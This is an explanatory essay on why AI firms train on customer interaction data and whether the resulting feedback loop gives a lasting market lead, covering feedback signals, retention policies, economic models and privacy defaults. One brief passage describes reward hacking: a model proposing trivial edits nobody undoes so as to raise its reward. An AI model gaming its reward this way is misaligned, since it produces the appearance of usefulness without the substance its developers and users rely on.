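# Why AI firms train on customer interactions, and whether it gives them a lasting lead

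## What interaction data is and how it could feed a growing lead

Interaction data is the record an AI firm can keep of how people use its products, including what they type and upload, what the model answers, how they rate the answer and what they do with it afterwards. These firms sell access to language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write prose or computer code. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, Anthropic sells Claude, and GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts software projects, sells the coding assistant Copilot. Many AI firms train later models on these records. If the training works, a firm with more customers collects more data, builds a better product and attracts still more customers. The industry calls this cycle a data flywheel. How long an early lead in AI can last depends partly on whether the cycle happens in practice and whether rivals can get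 the same benefit without the customers.

### One request and the record it leaves

When a developer finds that a program rejects 29 February as a date and types "fix the leap-year bug" into a coding assistant, the assistant sends the model much more than that sentence. GitHub began training on individual Copilot users' sessions in April 2026, unless they opt out. It says the data it may collect includes the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names, the project's structure and how the developer moves through it. The stored prompt therefore records a real problem and its context, and a firm with many such prompts can see what people want from its product.

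The model returns a proposed change. A firm learns little from this text alone, since its own model wrote it. The text becomes informative once the firm can link it to the developer's reaction, which can be as small as a keystroke. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide from the model-training software project RLinf, describes an editor plugin that logs a suggestion as accepted when the developer presses Tab. If the developer makes a different edit or lets ten seconds pass, the plugin logs a rejection.

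Feedback that a firm infers from behaviour in this way is called implicit feedback. Users provide it without extra effort, so firms can collect a lot of it, but it is noisy. If a developer ignores a suggestion because the phone rang, the log entry is the same as if they had thought the suggestion worthless. A developer may also accept a change and delete it a minute later. A firm can reduce the noise by checking later whether the accepted change is still there. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this as one of the signals at the code-editor company Cursor.

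A rewritten answer provides more information than a rejected one because it pairs a faulty solution with a correct one for the same task. The steps leading to the solution are useful too. GitHub first trained its model for predicting a developer's next edit on pull requests, the finished changes that developers submit for review. The resulting model tended not to change unfinished code. Pull requests show the final code but leave out most of the steps in between, which a record of live editing includes.

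Our developer might then write, "now it treats 1900 as a leap year". The complaint identifies the fault, which neither the keystroke nor the code could do. Explicit feedback, a rating that the user gives on purpose, is easier to interpret than behaviour, but users have to make the effort to give it. How much data the company collects with a rating depends on how the user gives it. When a user gives a thumbs up or down in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* The satisfaction survey in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, records only the rating unless the user agrees to a separate request for the transcript.

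### Keeping a record and training on it

Retention means keeping interaction data after the firm has answered the request. Training means using that data to change a model. Training requires some retention, because the firm has to keep a record until a training run uses it, but firms often retain data without training on it. OpenAI's API, for example, is the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. OpenAI does not train on what customers send through the API unless they opt in, but by default it keeps logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect abuse.

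Retention periods and permissions vary by account and type of record, as Anthropic's *Data usage* explains for Claude Code and Microsoft explains for Copilot. In the table, "engagement data" means the log of events in the editor, which GitHub (2023) lists separately from prompts and suggestions.

| Product and setting | What the firm keeps | Does it train its general models on this? |
|---|---|---|
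| OpenAI API, default terms | Abuse logs, up to 30 days | Only if the customer opts in |
| Claude Code, personal account, training allowed | Sessions, 5 years | Yes |
| Claude Code, personal account, training refused | Sessions, 30 days | No |
| Claude Code, transcript shared after the survey | Transcript, up to 6 months | No |
| Copilot Business, inside the editor | Engagement data, 2 years; no prompts or suggestions | No |

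Some business customers obtain zero data retention (ZDR), which OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines as a promise not to retain prompts or responses once the company has processed the request. OpenAI still keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and some API features cannot run without storing data. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a conversation that the user deletes will not be used in future training, but deleting it does not undo training that has already happened.

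Firms also keep records to detect misuse and evaluate models. Misuse detection can override a customer's privacy setting. Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train the models that enforce its rules, even if the user did not agree to general training. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* warns that a prompt that triggers an abuse detector may be stored even in Privacy Mode, the setting that rules out training. For evaluation, developers can run old requests through a new version of a model and compare the answers. Zed, a code editor that stores no prompts by default, asks for the user's consent before it uses data to evaluate or improve its AI features.

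Stored conversations also let a firm personalise a product without changing the model, by giving the model facts from a customer's earlier chats when it answers a new one. Firms can also use them to target advertising. In the test described in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to ads. Users who switch personalisation off still see ads, but OpenAI matches these to the current chat alone. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* states that Claude remains free of ads.

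Interaction records have many uses, so a firm's wish to keep them is weak evidence that they make models better. Anthropic's retention policy is more direct evidence that it keeps them for training, because the period rises from 30 days to five years only when the user permits training.

### How a record changes a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces and that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, which gives it broad knowledge but little sense of what a user wants. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and do tasks well. Interaction data is most directly useful at this stage.

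The simplest way to use interaction data is imitation. The firm shows the model the leap-year request with the developer's corrected code, and adjusts the weights so the model becomes more likely to write that code.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers, a procedure gives the answer a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For example, the firm might give +1 when a developer keeps an edit and −1 when the developer complains. If seven developers in ten keep edits that fix dates one way and the other three complain, that method's average reward is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the numbers are reversed for another method, its average is −0.4, and training shifts the model towards the first. A program can also supply the reward without customer feedback by running the repaired code against a set of tests, as long as the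 task has an answer that a program can check.

A reward is a proxy for what the firm wants, so a model can increase its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure, a problem called reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for edits that users keep might learn to propose trivial changes that nobody bothers to undo. More interaction data does not fix this if the scoring rule is wrong.

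A firm can also train without customers' records. Synthetic data is training material that models or simulated environments produce. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model so that it copies some of that model's skill. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run it and train it further.

### The data feedback loop

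In this loop, customers' use of the product produces records, the firm turns the records into training material, training improves the product, and the better product attracts more use, from new customers or from existing ones who rely on it more.

Any step in this loop can fail. A customer with zero data retention uses the product but adds nothing to the stock of prompts and answers. Turning records into training material also costs money. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, lists gathering, cleaning and securing data among the continuing expenses of firms that learn from customers, and says fully automated loops are very rare.

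The strength of the loop also depends on the product. Hagiu, an economist at Boston University, counts Google search and Spotify among the naturally strong loops, because each use clearly shows what the person wanted and the learning is automatic. Furniture and venture investing have weak loops, because use is hard to track or only becomes informative after years. A coding assistant probably has a fairly strong loop, because developers accept or reject its work within minutes. When a chatbot advises someone to change careers, its maker may never learn how things went. Chatbot makers partly compensate by asking users for feedback, for instance by showing two answers and letting them pick.

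A firm's lead may stop growing even if every step of the loop works. Imagine that 1,000 extra customers supply data that improves the product enough to attract another 500, whose data attracts 250. Each addition is half the previous one, so the firm ends up about 2,000 customers ahead and stays there. If instead the first 1,000 attract 1,200, and those attract 1,440, the lead compounds until something outside the loop stops it. Which pattern applies depends partly on how quickly the value of additional data declines, which Hagiu and Wright (2023) analyze formally in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*. The two economists have also written for managers about the belief that the cycle ends with competitors on the margins. Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can’t* quotes them as saying that "this thinking is usually wrong".

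### Three conditions for a lead that compounds

Interaction data can give one firm a growing lead only if the data improves the product, the improvement attracts more use, and rivals cannot get the same improvement another way.

Data can fail to improve a product when it is repetitive or a poor measure of quality. A model learns almost nothing from its ten-thousandth example of a leap-year bug. Extra customers help most with rare tasks, which a firm with few users may never see, and the benefit depends on how often such tasks come up. A model trained on what users click may also get better at attracting clicks without becoming more useful.

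A better product does not automatically get used more. An employer may have chosen the assistant for its staff, or a cheaper one may be good enough. Small gains are also hard for customers to notice. If developers keep 2% more of an assistant's edits, a firm that logs millions of edits can detect the change, but a single developer almost certainly cannot. A firm can also keep customers after its product stops improving if switching is a nuisance, in which case its lead does not come from fresh data.

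Rivals have several ways around a shortage of customers. They can buy data, pay programmers to write and grade examples, generate synthetic data, distil a competitor's model or start from an open-weight one. They can also hire people who know which training methods worked. Economists call what leaks to rivals in these ways a spillover. Hagiu argues that buying data is easier than acquiring users, and that public datasets and open models make an unassailable position hard to build. He makes an exception for firms whose customer data is truly unique, but thinks they are rare. How quickly rivals can copy an improvement matters as much as whether they can. If they can always reproduce it within six months, the leader stays six months ahead and the gap never widens. If they can reproduce it at once, everyone's product improves and no firm pulls ahead.

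### Learning for everyone and learning for one customer

Firms can pool what they learn from customers or keep it separate for each one, and the choice changes the barrier a rival faces. GitHub says that training on individual developers' sessions will improve its models "for all users", which is across-user learning. A newcomer then has to compete with a product that thousands of other users have already made better for each new customer. Economists call this a data network effect. Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) limits the term to cases where what a firm learns from some users improves the experience of others.

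Within-user learning uses a customer's own history to improve the product for that customer. Hagiu's example is a language model customised for a single company, which improves as employees use it, without passing anything into the general model. The longer the company uses the model, the more it would lose by leaving. A company that has not yet chosen a supplier has no such history to lose, so a newcomer can compete for it on more equal terms. A contract clause that forbids training shared models stops across-user learning, but a customised model can keep improving as long as someone stores the history it needs.

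### Which evidence bears on which condition

Economic models can show what follows if data improves a product at a given rate, but someone has to measure that rate. Contract terms, prices and takeovers indicate how much managers think interaction data is worth, but managers can be mistaken. Privacy law and the demands of business customers determine how much usable data firms get from customer interactions.

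Search engines offer a long record of whether more data makes a better product, although ranking web pages is a different task from writing code. AI firms' reports from live products are closer to the case, but the firms choose what to publish. Controlled experiments can compare user data with its substitutes, so they also help show whether rivals can manage without it. Distillation, open-weight releases and the movement of staff are evidence about rivals' access. Only market evidence can show whether improvements attract users, but the firm with the most users may also have the most computing power and money, which makes it hard to credit its success to any one of them.

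## When economic theory predicts that learning from customers compounds

Economists have built several models of the data feedback loop, and they disagree about how often a head start in data decides who wins the market. An example with two firms and some arithmetic is enough to illustrate the basic mechanism.

### A lead that grows and a lead that fades

This example uses invented numbers for illustration. Two firms sell similar chatbots. In each round, a firm collects data in proportion to its share of the previous round's customers. Its product's quality is a·ln(data), where ln is the natural logarithm and a measures how much the product gains from data. The logarithm gives data diminishing returns, because each doubling adds the same amount to quality but takes twice as much new data as the doubling before. A firm's share in the next round is 1/2 + b·(quality gap), where b measures how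 readily customers move to the better product. Shares cannot go below 0 or above 1.

If the leader has share s, its rival has 1 − s, and the quality gap is a·ln(s/(1 − s)). The leader's next share is therefore

1/2 + ab·ln(s/(1 − s)).

Only the product of a and b matters, so even very useful data does little for a firm if customers do not respond to quality. When the leader is only slightly ahead, with a share of 1/2 + x, the logarithm is close to 4x. A lead of x then becomes 4ab·x, so it grows only if 4ab > 1.

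A firm with two-thirds of the customers collects twice as much data as its rival. If ab = 0.3, its market share rises to 71% in the next round and its lead grows. If ab = 0.2, its share falls to 64% and its lead shrinks.

| Leader's share now | Next round if ab = 0.3 | Next round if ab = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 60% | 62.2% | 58.1% |
| 80% | 91.6% | 77.7% |
| 90% | 100% | 93.9% |

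With ab = 0.3, every lead grows, and a firm that starts with 60% of the market has all of it after seven rounds. With ab = 0.2, a lead fades if the larger firm starts with less than about 85% of the market. Above that share, the lead grows until the firm has a monopoly, because the smaller firm has almost no data left to learn from. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025), a model of competition between language-model firms, has a similar threshold. When its measure of data network effects exceeds 1, small initial differences can tip the market towards one firm.

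The example leaves out prices, customers who think about the future, and differences in computing power. Computing power matters because customers bring in money to pay for it, as well as data. In the Network Law Review, Thibault Schrepel and Sandy Pentland describe the loop as one in which more users also help a firm afford expensive training. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, list computing power, talent and data as key inputs.

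Even a loop that is too weak to compound can magnify such an advantage. Suppose ab = 0.2 and one firm's extra computing power is worth two percentage points of market share in every round. Without the loop, the firm would have 52% of the market. With the loop, it starts from an equal share and settles at about 61%, because each gain in share brings a little more data. An observer could easily think that data created this lead, when it began with the extra computing power.

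### Diminishing returns and stale data

Leads can compound even with diminishing returns, as the example shows, although people often cite diminishing returns as the reason data loops run out. Compounding depends on whether a smaller firm can get nearly the same benefit from less data. If quality rises with the logarithm of data, the smaller firm never quite can. A firm with 60% of customers has one and a half times as much data as its rival, and if both collect a hundred times more, that ratio and the quality gap stay the same. If quality has a ceiling, growth in the market brings both firms closer to it and the gap shrinks.

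Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Is knowledge power?*, cite smart thermostats as a product that quickly learns most of what it needs. They think this helps explain why Nest, the first producer, now faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell. The leader is better protected when its product's value keeps rising steadily with use, even if the total value of learning is the same.

A flattening curve can also be misleading if it measures accuracy instead of value to customers. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, where moderate use may give 90% accuracy but 99.99% takes far more. The last few points are worth a great deal because mistakes can kill people. Small gains in accuracy may also be valuable in a coding assistant that a company wants to leave unsupervised. A real product's position on its curve has to be measured, and researchers have attempted this most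 thoroughly for search engines.

Some products also need a minimum amount of data before they improve at all. Hagiu and Wright analyze this case with an S-shaped learning curve, which starts flat, rises and then levels off. While both firms are on the first flat part, their distance from the point where learning starts to improve the product matters more than which has more data. A technical advance that moves both firms closer to that point helps the one that was already nearer, because its advantage arrives sooner. Once both are on the rising part, an advance that reduces the learning left before the curve levels off helps the firm that is behind.

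Data also goes stale, for example when a software library changes and old corrections no longer apply. Hagiu and Wright point out that a firm cannot build a lasting advantage on data that quickly loses its relevance. But staleness mainly removes the benefit of having started early, since the firm with the most customers today still collects the most fresh data. In the two-firm example, leads compound when ab = 0.3 even though data lasts only one round. If the firms could train on everything they had ever collected, a small lead would still grow only if 4ab > 1, but shares would change more slowly because each round's data would be a smaller share of the total.

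In Hagiu and Wright's account, data on rare cases goes out of date more slowly. A self-driving car may encounter dust storms very rarely, so an old record of one can remain useful.

### Pricing low now to gain data

In the example, a firm that is behind can only wait. In Hagiu and Wright's model, firms compete on price, so a firm that is behind can cut its price to attract customers and learn from them.

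In their model, an incumbent and an entrant with the same cost per customer compete over an unlimited number of periods. All customers value the products in the same way, so in each period the firm that offers the better value for money serves the whole market. A product's value is its standalone value, which is what it would be worth without customer data, plus the value that data adds. The firm's learning function gives this added value based on how many periods the firm has served the market. The function never falls, and in the basic version it eventually stops rising. The two firms can have different learning functions, so one may learn faster or have a higher ceiling.

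Each firm knows that serving customers now will improve its product later, so it is willing to lose money now, up to the amount that winning those customers would add to its future profits. Part of that gain comes from keeping the customers' data from its rival.

Working backwards from the point where both firms have learned everything they can, Hagiu and Wright find a simple rule for who wins. Let f(n) be the value that data adds after n periods of sales, and N the number of periods a firm has already served. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a dollar earned next period. The firm's learning is then worth

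(1 − δ)·[f(N) + δ·f(N + 1) + δ²·f(N + 2) + …].

A firm's learning value is an average of what data would add if the firm won every period from now on, with more weight on the near future. The firm with the higher total of standalone value and learning value wins now and in every later period. Past data raises the total, but a firm with less data can win if it has enough left to learn.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two products have the same standalone value and the incumbent has finished learning, so its data adds 10 in every period. The entrant's data adds nothing in the first period, 8 in the second and 14 from then on. To attract customers, the entrant must sell at 10 below cost in the first period and 2 below cost in the second. After that it can charge 4 above cost. If δ = 0.9, the entrant's learning is worth a discounted average of 12.06 per period, more than the incumbent's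 10, and it takes the market. If δ = 0.5, the average is 5.5, and the later profits don't make up for the early losses.

The firm that creates the most total value over time always wins, but customers do not necessarily share the benefit. What they get depends on the best offer from the losing firm. As the winner improves, the loser becomes less willing to sell below cost, so the winner can keep more of the gain and customers can end up worse off.

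A data loop can also improve products without raising profits, because firms can give up the expected gains in competing for the data. Hagiu and Wright find that when two firms have different learning functions and are almost evenly matched, their combined profits are lower than if neither could learn anything more.

### Personal histories and customers' beliefs

The results so far are for across-user learning. For within-user learning, Hagiu and Wright count how often a particular customer has used the product and let firms offer each customer a different price. The rule for who wins is the same, but the winner earns less as long as one of the firms still has something to learn.

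The difference comes from how customers think about the future. Under across-user learning, no single customer among millions affects which firm learns more, so each takes the best deal today. Under within-user learning, a customer who chooses the winner again makes its product harder to leave, which weakens the rival offer that limits the winner's future prices. Customers who understand this want a better deal up front. If customers ignore the future, the winner earns as much as it would from across-user learning.

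Customers don't have to guess what other people will do in either of these cases, but they do when a product improves while they are using it, or when they buy it once and keep it for years. Hagiu and Wright compare two kinds of belief customers might hold in those situations. If customers expect everyone to settle on the product that is best for them as a group, the firm that creates more value still wins. If they expect everyone to stay with the incumbent whenever that is a possible outcome, the incumbent sometimes wins with a product that creates less value.

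Combining the two kinds of learning creates the same problem, even when both products are free and customers can switch at any time. A customer who expects everyone else to choose the incumbent has reason to choose it too, both to benefit from what it learns from them and to build up a personal history there. If both firms start with no data and customers expect each other to choose the incumbent, the entrant's standalone product has to be better by the discounted value of whichever kind of learning is worth less. This handicap disappears if either kind is worth nothing. Hagiu and Wright suggest that Google has this advantage in search, even though users can freely switch to Bing. A chatbot that trains on everyone's conversations and also remembers each user's earlier chats learns in both ways.

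### Why ordinary network effects are usually stronger

An ordinary network effect exists when people want a product because others use it, as with a social network or a marketplace. On the classified-ads site Craigslist, sellers attract buyers, who in turn attract more sellers. A newcomer with a better website still has to persuade both groups to move. By Hagiu's figures, Craigslist had revenue of about $660 million in 2021 with 50 employees.

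Users of a data-driven product mostly care whether it works, not whether other people use it. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, argue that this makes the leader easier to challenge. A rival can sometimes get all the data it needs from a few large business customers, and a better algorithm can partly make up for having less data. Challengers to a social network usually have no similar way to catch up.

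Customers' expectations also tend to protect the leader less. People who buy a games console think about which one their friends and the game studios will choose, but few chatbot users work out how much better the product will get if everyone else joins too. Chatbot users are more likely to compare the products as they are now, which gives a good newcomer a chance.

A data loop also needs constant work. Hagiu and Wright contrast it with products that have ordinary network effects, which Scott Cook, a co-founder of the software company Intuit, said "get better while I sleep".

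A marketplace loses value when its users leave, but a firm that learns from customers can still use what it learned from them after they go. Hagiu and Wright's claim that data loops are weaker is a judgement about typical products and does not follow from the mathematics of their model. If the data is hard to replace and keeps adding value, the loop can be strong.

### A model in which markets tip

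Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, find that data pushes markets towards one dominant firm under very mild conditions. In their model, two firms offer users a free product, so they do not compete on price. Each earns revenue, for example from advertising, in proportion to its share of demand. The firms take turns investing in quality, and each firm's demand depends on the difference in quality between them.

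In this model, data makes improvement cheaper. A firm that had a share D of demand in the previous period, and now wants to raise its quality by x, pays

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D).

Here γ measures how hard it is to innovate and α measures how important user data is. The second term is largest for a firm with no customers and falls to zero for a firm with the whole market. A larger firm can therefore improve more cheaply, which wins it more customers and lowers its costs again.

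Both firms have customers only while the difference in their quality is between −1 and 1. The range of starting differences from which both keep some customers throughout shrinks towards zero as the number of periods grows. With α = 0.4 and γ = 1, values that Prüfer and Schottmüller use in a simulation, their formula implies that after 30 periods this range is less than about 0.13 wide, out of a possible 2.

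Once the market has tipped, innovation nearly stops. The smaller firm knows that the leader could match any improvement more cheaply, so it stops investing. The leader then has little reason to invest either, and its data serves mainly to deter competitors.

Prüfer and Schottmüller also let quality decay when firms do not invest. Decay works against tipping because the better product has more quality to lose. With the same values of α and γ, their result still holds as long as quality falls by less than about 9.5% per period, although the leader has to keep investing a little.

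In Hagiu and Wright's model, one firm also serves everyone, so the two models differ mainly in how much a head start matters. Much of the difference comes from prices. Hagiu and Wright's entrant can attract customers by selling below cost, and it is willing to lose more money if it expects to learn more. If Hagiu and Wright fix prices at zero under across-user learning, customers compare only the current products, and a firm that would be better in the long run can lose. Prüfer and Schottmüller assume throughout that firms can't compete on price.

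Prüfer and Schottmüller also put no upper limit on quality, so the leader can always use its lower costs to move further ahead. They acknowledge that with a limit, the smaller firm could catch up if some customers always preferred it. In Hagiu and Wright's model, the entrant has a chance because it has a different learning function, and they show that this chance does not depend on a limit on quality. Prüfer and Schottmüller's main version gives both firms the same technology. When they consider an entrant with better technology, it can win only if its advantage is large, and some entrants with better technology stay out.

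AI firms fit neither economic model exactly. They charge for some products, so a newcomer can undercut an established firm's prices. The maker of a free chatbot can't lower its price, but it can still offer a more expensive model or higher usage limits at a loss. Only firms with enough money to cover the cost can win customers this way.

The models also differ in how far a lead might spread. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's account, a firm can use data from one market to enter another where the same data is useful, and come to dominate it too. Their example is Google Maps, because Google's search engine had already collected a huge number of geographical queries. Hagiu and Wright think people often exaggerate this advantage. They cite x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email. Its founder said that Google's calendars and emails contained no examples of an AI agent negotiating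 with a person, so Google would have had to collect that data from scratch.

### When rivals obtain part of the data

The two-firm example assumed that each firm learns only from its own customers. Now let each firm also obtain a fraction f of the other's data. This is the spillover. The leader has s + f(1 − s) units of data and its rival has (1 − s) + fs. For small leads, the condition for growth becomes

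4ab(1 − f)/(1 + f) > 1.

With ab = 0.3 and f = 0.2, the left side falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and every lead fades. A leader with 60% of the market drops to 58% in the next round, and one with 90% drops to 86%. Even a firm with the whole market would lose customers.

It takes less spillover to stop a leader from pulling away than to remove one that already dominates. With ab = 0.3, small leads begin to fade once f is above about 9%, but a complete monopoly survives until f reaches about 19%. Between those levels, the outcome depends on whether the spillover begins before one firm dominates.

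In practice, rivals may get a product improvement without seeing the data behind it, as they can through distillation. *Is knowledge power?* points out that competitors can copy a visible software feature more easily than an improvement hidden inside a complex process.

A leader has good reason not to share data voluntarily. In the example with f = 0.2, sharing gives a leader with 60% of customers 13% more data and its rival 30% more. Both products improve, but the leader loses ground. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) analyzes this dilemma for firms that compete on model quality. Sharing always makes a firm's own model more precise, but the firm may lose market share.

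Governments could force firms to share their data. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, this removes the cause of tipping, because both firms can then use all the data and face the same costs. They find that sharing can still raise or lower overall welfare, since two active firms duplicate some spending on innovation. Their numerical results suggest that sharing raises welfare when data is important enough.

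Hagiu and Wright are more cautious about mandatory data sharing because an entrant that expects to receive data has less reason to sell at a loss to get it. Suppose data adds 10 to the value of either firm's product, the incumbent already has it, and the entrant would get it by serving the market for one period. If the entrant's product is better by 5 without the data and both firms value future profits enough, the entrant will sell at 5 below cost to win customers now. If it knows it will legally receive the data next period anyway, it can wait. The incumbent then wins the first period and charges 5 above cost, so customers are worse off in that period and gain nothing later.

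If the entrant's standalone product is no better, it would never have won those customers, and the incumbent could have charged 10 above cost indefinitely. Data sharing ends that markup, so Hagiu and Wright conclude that sharing helps customers most clearly when the firm receiving the data is far behind. They raise a related concern that privacy rules that slow learning for every firm make it harder for an entrant to catch up but do little harm to an incumbent that has already learned what it needs.

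Data sharing also leaves customers' incentives unchanged. Cong, an economist at Cornell, models platforms whose users ignore how their data affects other people's service and market concentration. Firms then collect too much or too little data, and neither data sharing nor privacy protection fully corrects this. As a possible alternative, the model includes a "user union" that would coordinate users' decisions about their data.

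## What terms of service, prices and takeovers reveal about the wish to keep user data

The economic models leave open how much customer data improves an AI product. AI firms can best measure this, but they publish few of their measurements. Their conduct gives some indication of what they believe. A firm that pays for data, or risks upsetting customers by changing its terms to collect more, must expect something in return, though it may be wrong about what it will get.

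### Anthropic's new default

Before the autumn of 2025, Anthropic generally trained on consumers' conversations with Claude only if they had opted in. On 28 August 2025 it announced that it would ask every consumer to choose whether to allow this training. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions run from those accounts. It did not cover customers on commercial terms, such as companies using Claude for Work, schools using Claude for Education and developers using the API.

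New users chose whether to allow training on their chats when they signed up. Existing users saw a pop-up and had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude, after Anthropic postponed the policy's start from 28 September. The pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training that was already set to "On", according to *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a notice from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI). Anyone who pressed "Accept" without changing the switch agreed to training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, therefore describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

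The default setting can greatly affect how much data a firm collects. Suppose that only one user in ten ever changes it, whatever the default. The firm then gets 10% of users' conversations if they have to opt in and 90% if they have to opt out. If quality rises with the logarithm of data, as in the two-firm example, nine times as much data improves quality slightly more than three doublings would. Users who opt in are also probably more interested in AI than most, so a firm that learns only from them may miss the problems other users have.

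Anthropic said it wanted the data to improve future models' coding, analysis and reasoning, and to make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. It said this would lead to better models "for all users", so the stated aim was across-user learning. The change applied only to new conversations and old ones that a user resumed.

Anthropic risked its reputation to get this data, which suggests that its managers thought the data would help. But the company had already built one of the leading models under the opt-in rule. Consumer conversations on this scale were evidently not necessary to build a leading model in 2025, even if they have helped Anthropic since.

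### Consumer defaults at other firms

The change brought Anthropic into line with its main American competitors. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the chatbot policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They chose these firms because all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. They cited an estimate that the six had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

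The researchers, all at Stanford University, started from each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed the links to documents about its chatbot. They also opened new accounts to find policies that users see only when they sign up or look through the settings. This produced 28 documents. They labelled the passages by hand because they did not trust language models to do it accurately. The categories came mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each set of labels.

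The table shows what they found for consumer accounts, including Anthropic's later change. Copilot here means Microsoft's general chatbot, not GitHub's coding assistant.

| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default? | Can users opt out? | How long the firm keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova | Yes, judging by an on-screen notice | Not specified | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic's Claude | Yes | Yes | 5 years, or 30 days if the user refuses training |
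| Google Gemini | Yes | Yes, but not clearly explained | 18 months, or 3 or 36 months if the user prefers |
| Meta AI | Yes | Not specified | Indefinitely |
| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Yes | For a limited time |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely |

The time limits have exceptions. If a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for three years, separately from the user's account. King and colleagues conclude that all six firms appear to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks.

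Other firms have adopted similar defaults. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, trained on consumers' chats in 2025 unless they opted out, and GitHub began doing the same with individual Copilot accounts in April 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (October 2026) that many AI tools collect data by default.

Several firms also use data from outside the chatbot. Microsoft's policy covers activity on its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and its advertisements. Meta uses public and shared material such as posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. A start-up has no equivalent data, even if a million people try its chatbot.

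Microsoft, on the other hand, does not train on the contents of files that people upload to Copilot or on the chats of signed-in users under 18, and it says it removes names, addresses and other identifying details before training. These limits suggest that Microsoft thinks the extra data is worth less than the trouble it could cause.

The policies are better evidence of what firms want permission to do than of what they do. Lawyers often write that a company "may" use data so that it does not have to change the policy later. King and colleagues assume that a firm with such a clause trains on the data unless it says otherwise. This is sensible for someone deciding what to type, but we cannot use it to estimate what share of conversations ends up in a training run. Six similar policies are also weaker evidence than six independent judgements, since a firm may collect data only because it fears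 being the only one without it.

Policies also change for reasons unrelated to the value of training data. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that product launches and regulators' actions are the main causes of edits. Many of these edits concern first-party data, which a firm collects directly from its users. A firm that adds a memory feature to its chatbot, for example, needs permission to keep old chats even if it never trains on them.

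### Businesses get different terms

All these defaults apply to consumers. AI firms typically exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer opts in. King and colleagues criticise this as a "two-tiered system", in which paying customers get privacy by default and consumers do not. At Anthropic, though, the default depends on the type of contract, not on whether the customer pays. Anthropic showed paying subscribers to Claude Pro and Max a training switch set to "On".

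AI firms may lose useful training data by excluding what business customers type. A bank's programmers work on large, old and unusual systems that a hobbyist never sees, and data from extra customers helps most with rare tasks. AI firms exclude this data anyway, probably because companies with trade secrets would otherwise buy from someone else. The AI firms must expect to lose more revenue by insisting on the data than they would gain from training on it.

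This comparison sets a loose upper limit on the value of the data. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for an assistant and would leave if its supplier trained on its code. If the supplier makes $300,000 a year in profit from the contract, it should let the company keep its code private unless the data is worth more than that. Even if the data were worth $250,000, a lot for one customer's records, the supplier would be right to give it up. Business data could therefore be quite valuable even though suppliers exempt it from training.

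An AI firm loses very little revenue by collecting data from most consumers, because a single user has no power to negotiate and many never look at the data setting. The same firm can therefore want data from both consumers and businesses but collect it only from consumers.

### Prices for shared data

Few AI firms tell consumers what their data is worth. Anthropic's notice offered no discount or credit to people who allowed training, and subscribers pay the same either way. If the average person's chats were worth $10 a month to the company, it would have good reason to offer a few dollars for them. The lack of such an offer suggests that one ordinary user's data is worth little on its own, though the data of millions together may be worth a great deal.

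Firms may have other reasons not to pay users for their data. Most users already provide it by leaving a default setting unchanged. An offer of money would also draw attention to the setting, and some people who had never thought about it might then refuse. California law complicates such offers because it gives people a right to equal treatment when they use their privacy rights.

AI firms have made developers more explicit offers of free use in exchange for data. In 2025, Google's terms for the Gemini API allowed it to use what developers submitted on the free tier to improve its products, but not what they submitted on the paid tier. That same year, OpenAI gave some API customers a daily allowance of free tokens, the pieces of text it bills by, if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs for training.

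The data's value is hard to work out from these offers. A free tier also attracts developers who may pay later, so Google could have wanted one even if it learned nothing from the traffic. OpenAI's tokens cost less to produce than customers pay for them. If an allowance sells for $10 and costs $3 to supply, OpenAI only needs to value the customer's data at $3 for the offer to be worthwhile, or less if free use leads to paid use. But the condition attached to the tokens shows that OpenAI was willing to give something up for the data.

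Firms also license text from other companies. King and colleagues mention reports that Google has licensed data from the discussion site Reddit, and in 2024 Reuters put the price at about $60 million a year. Reddit's posts are conversations between people, so they don't include a model's answers or users' reactions to them. The deal is still a useful comparison because Google paid only for data, not for a business as well.

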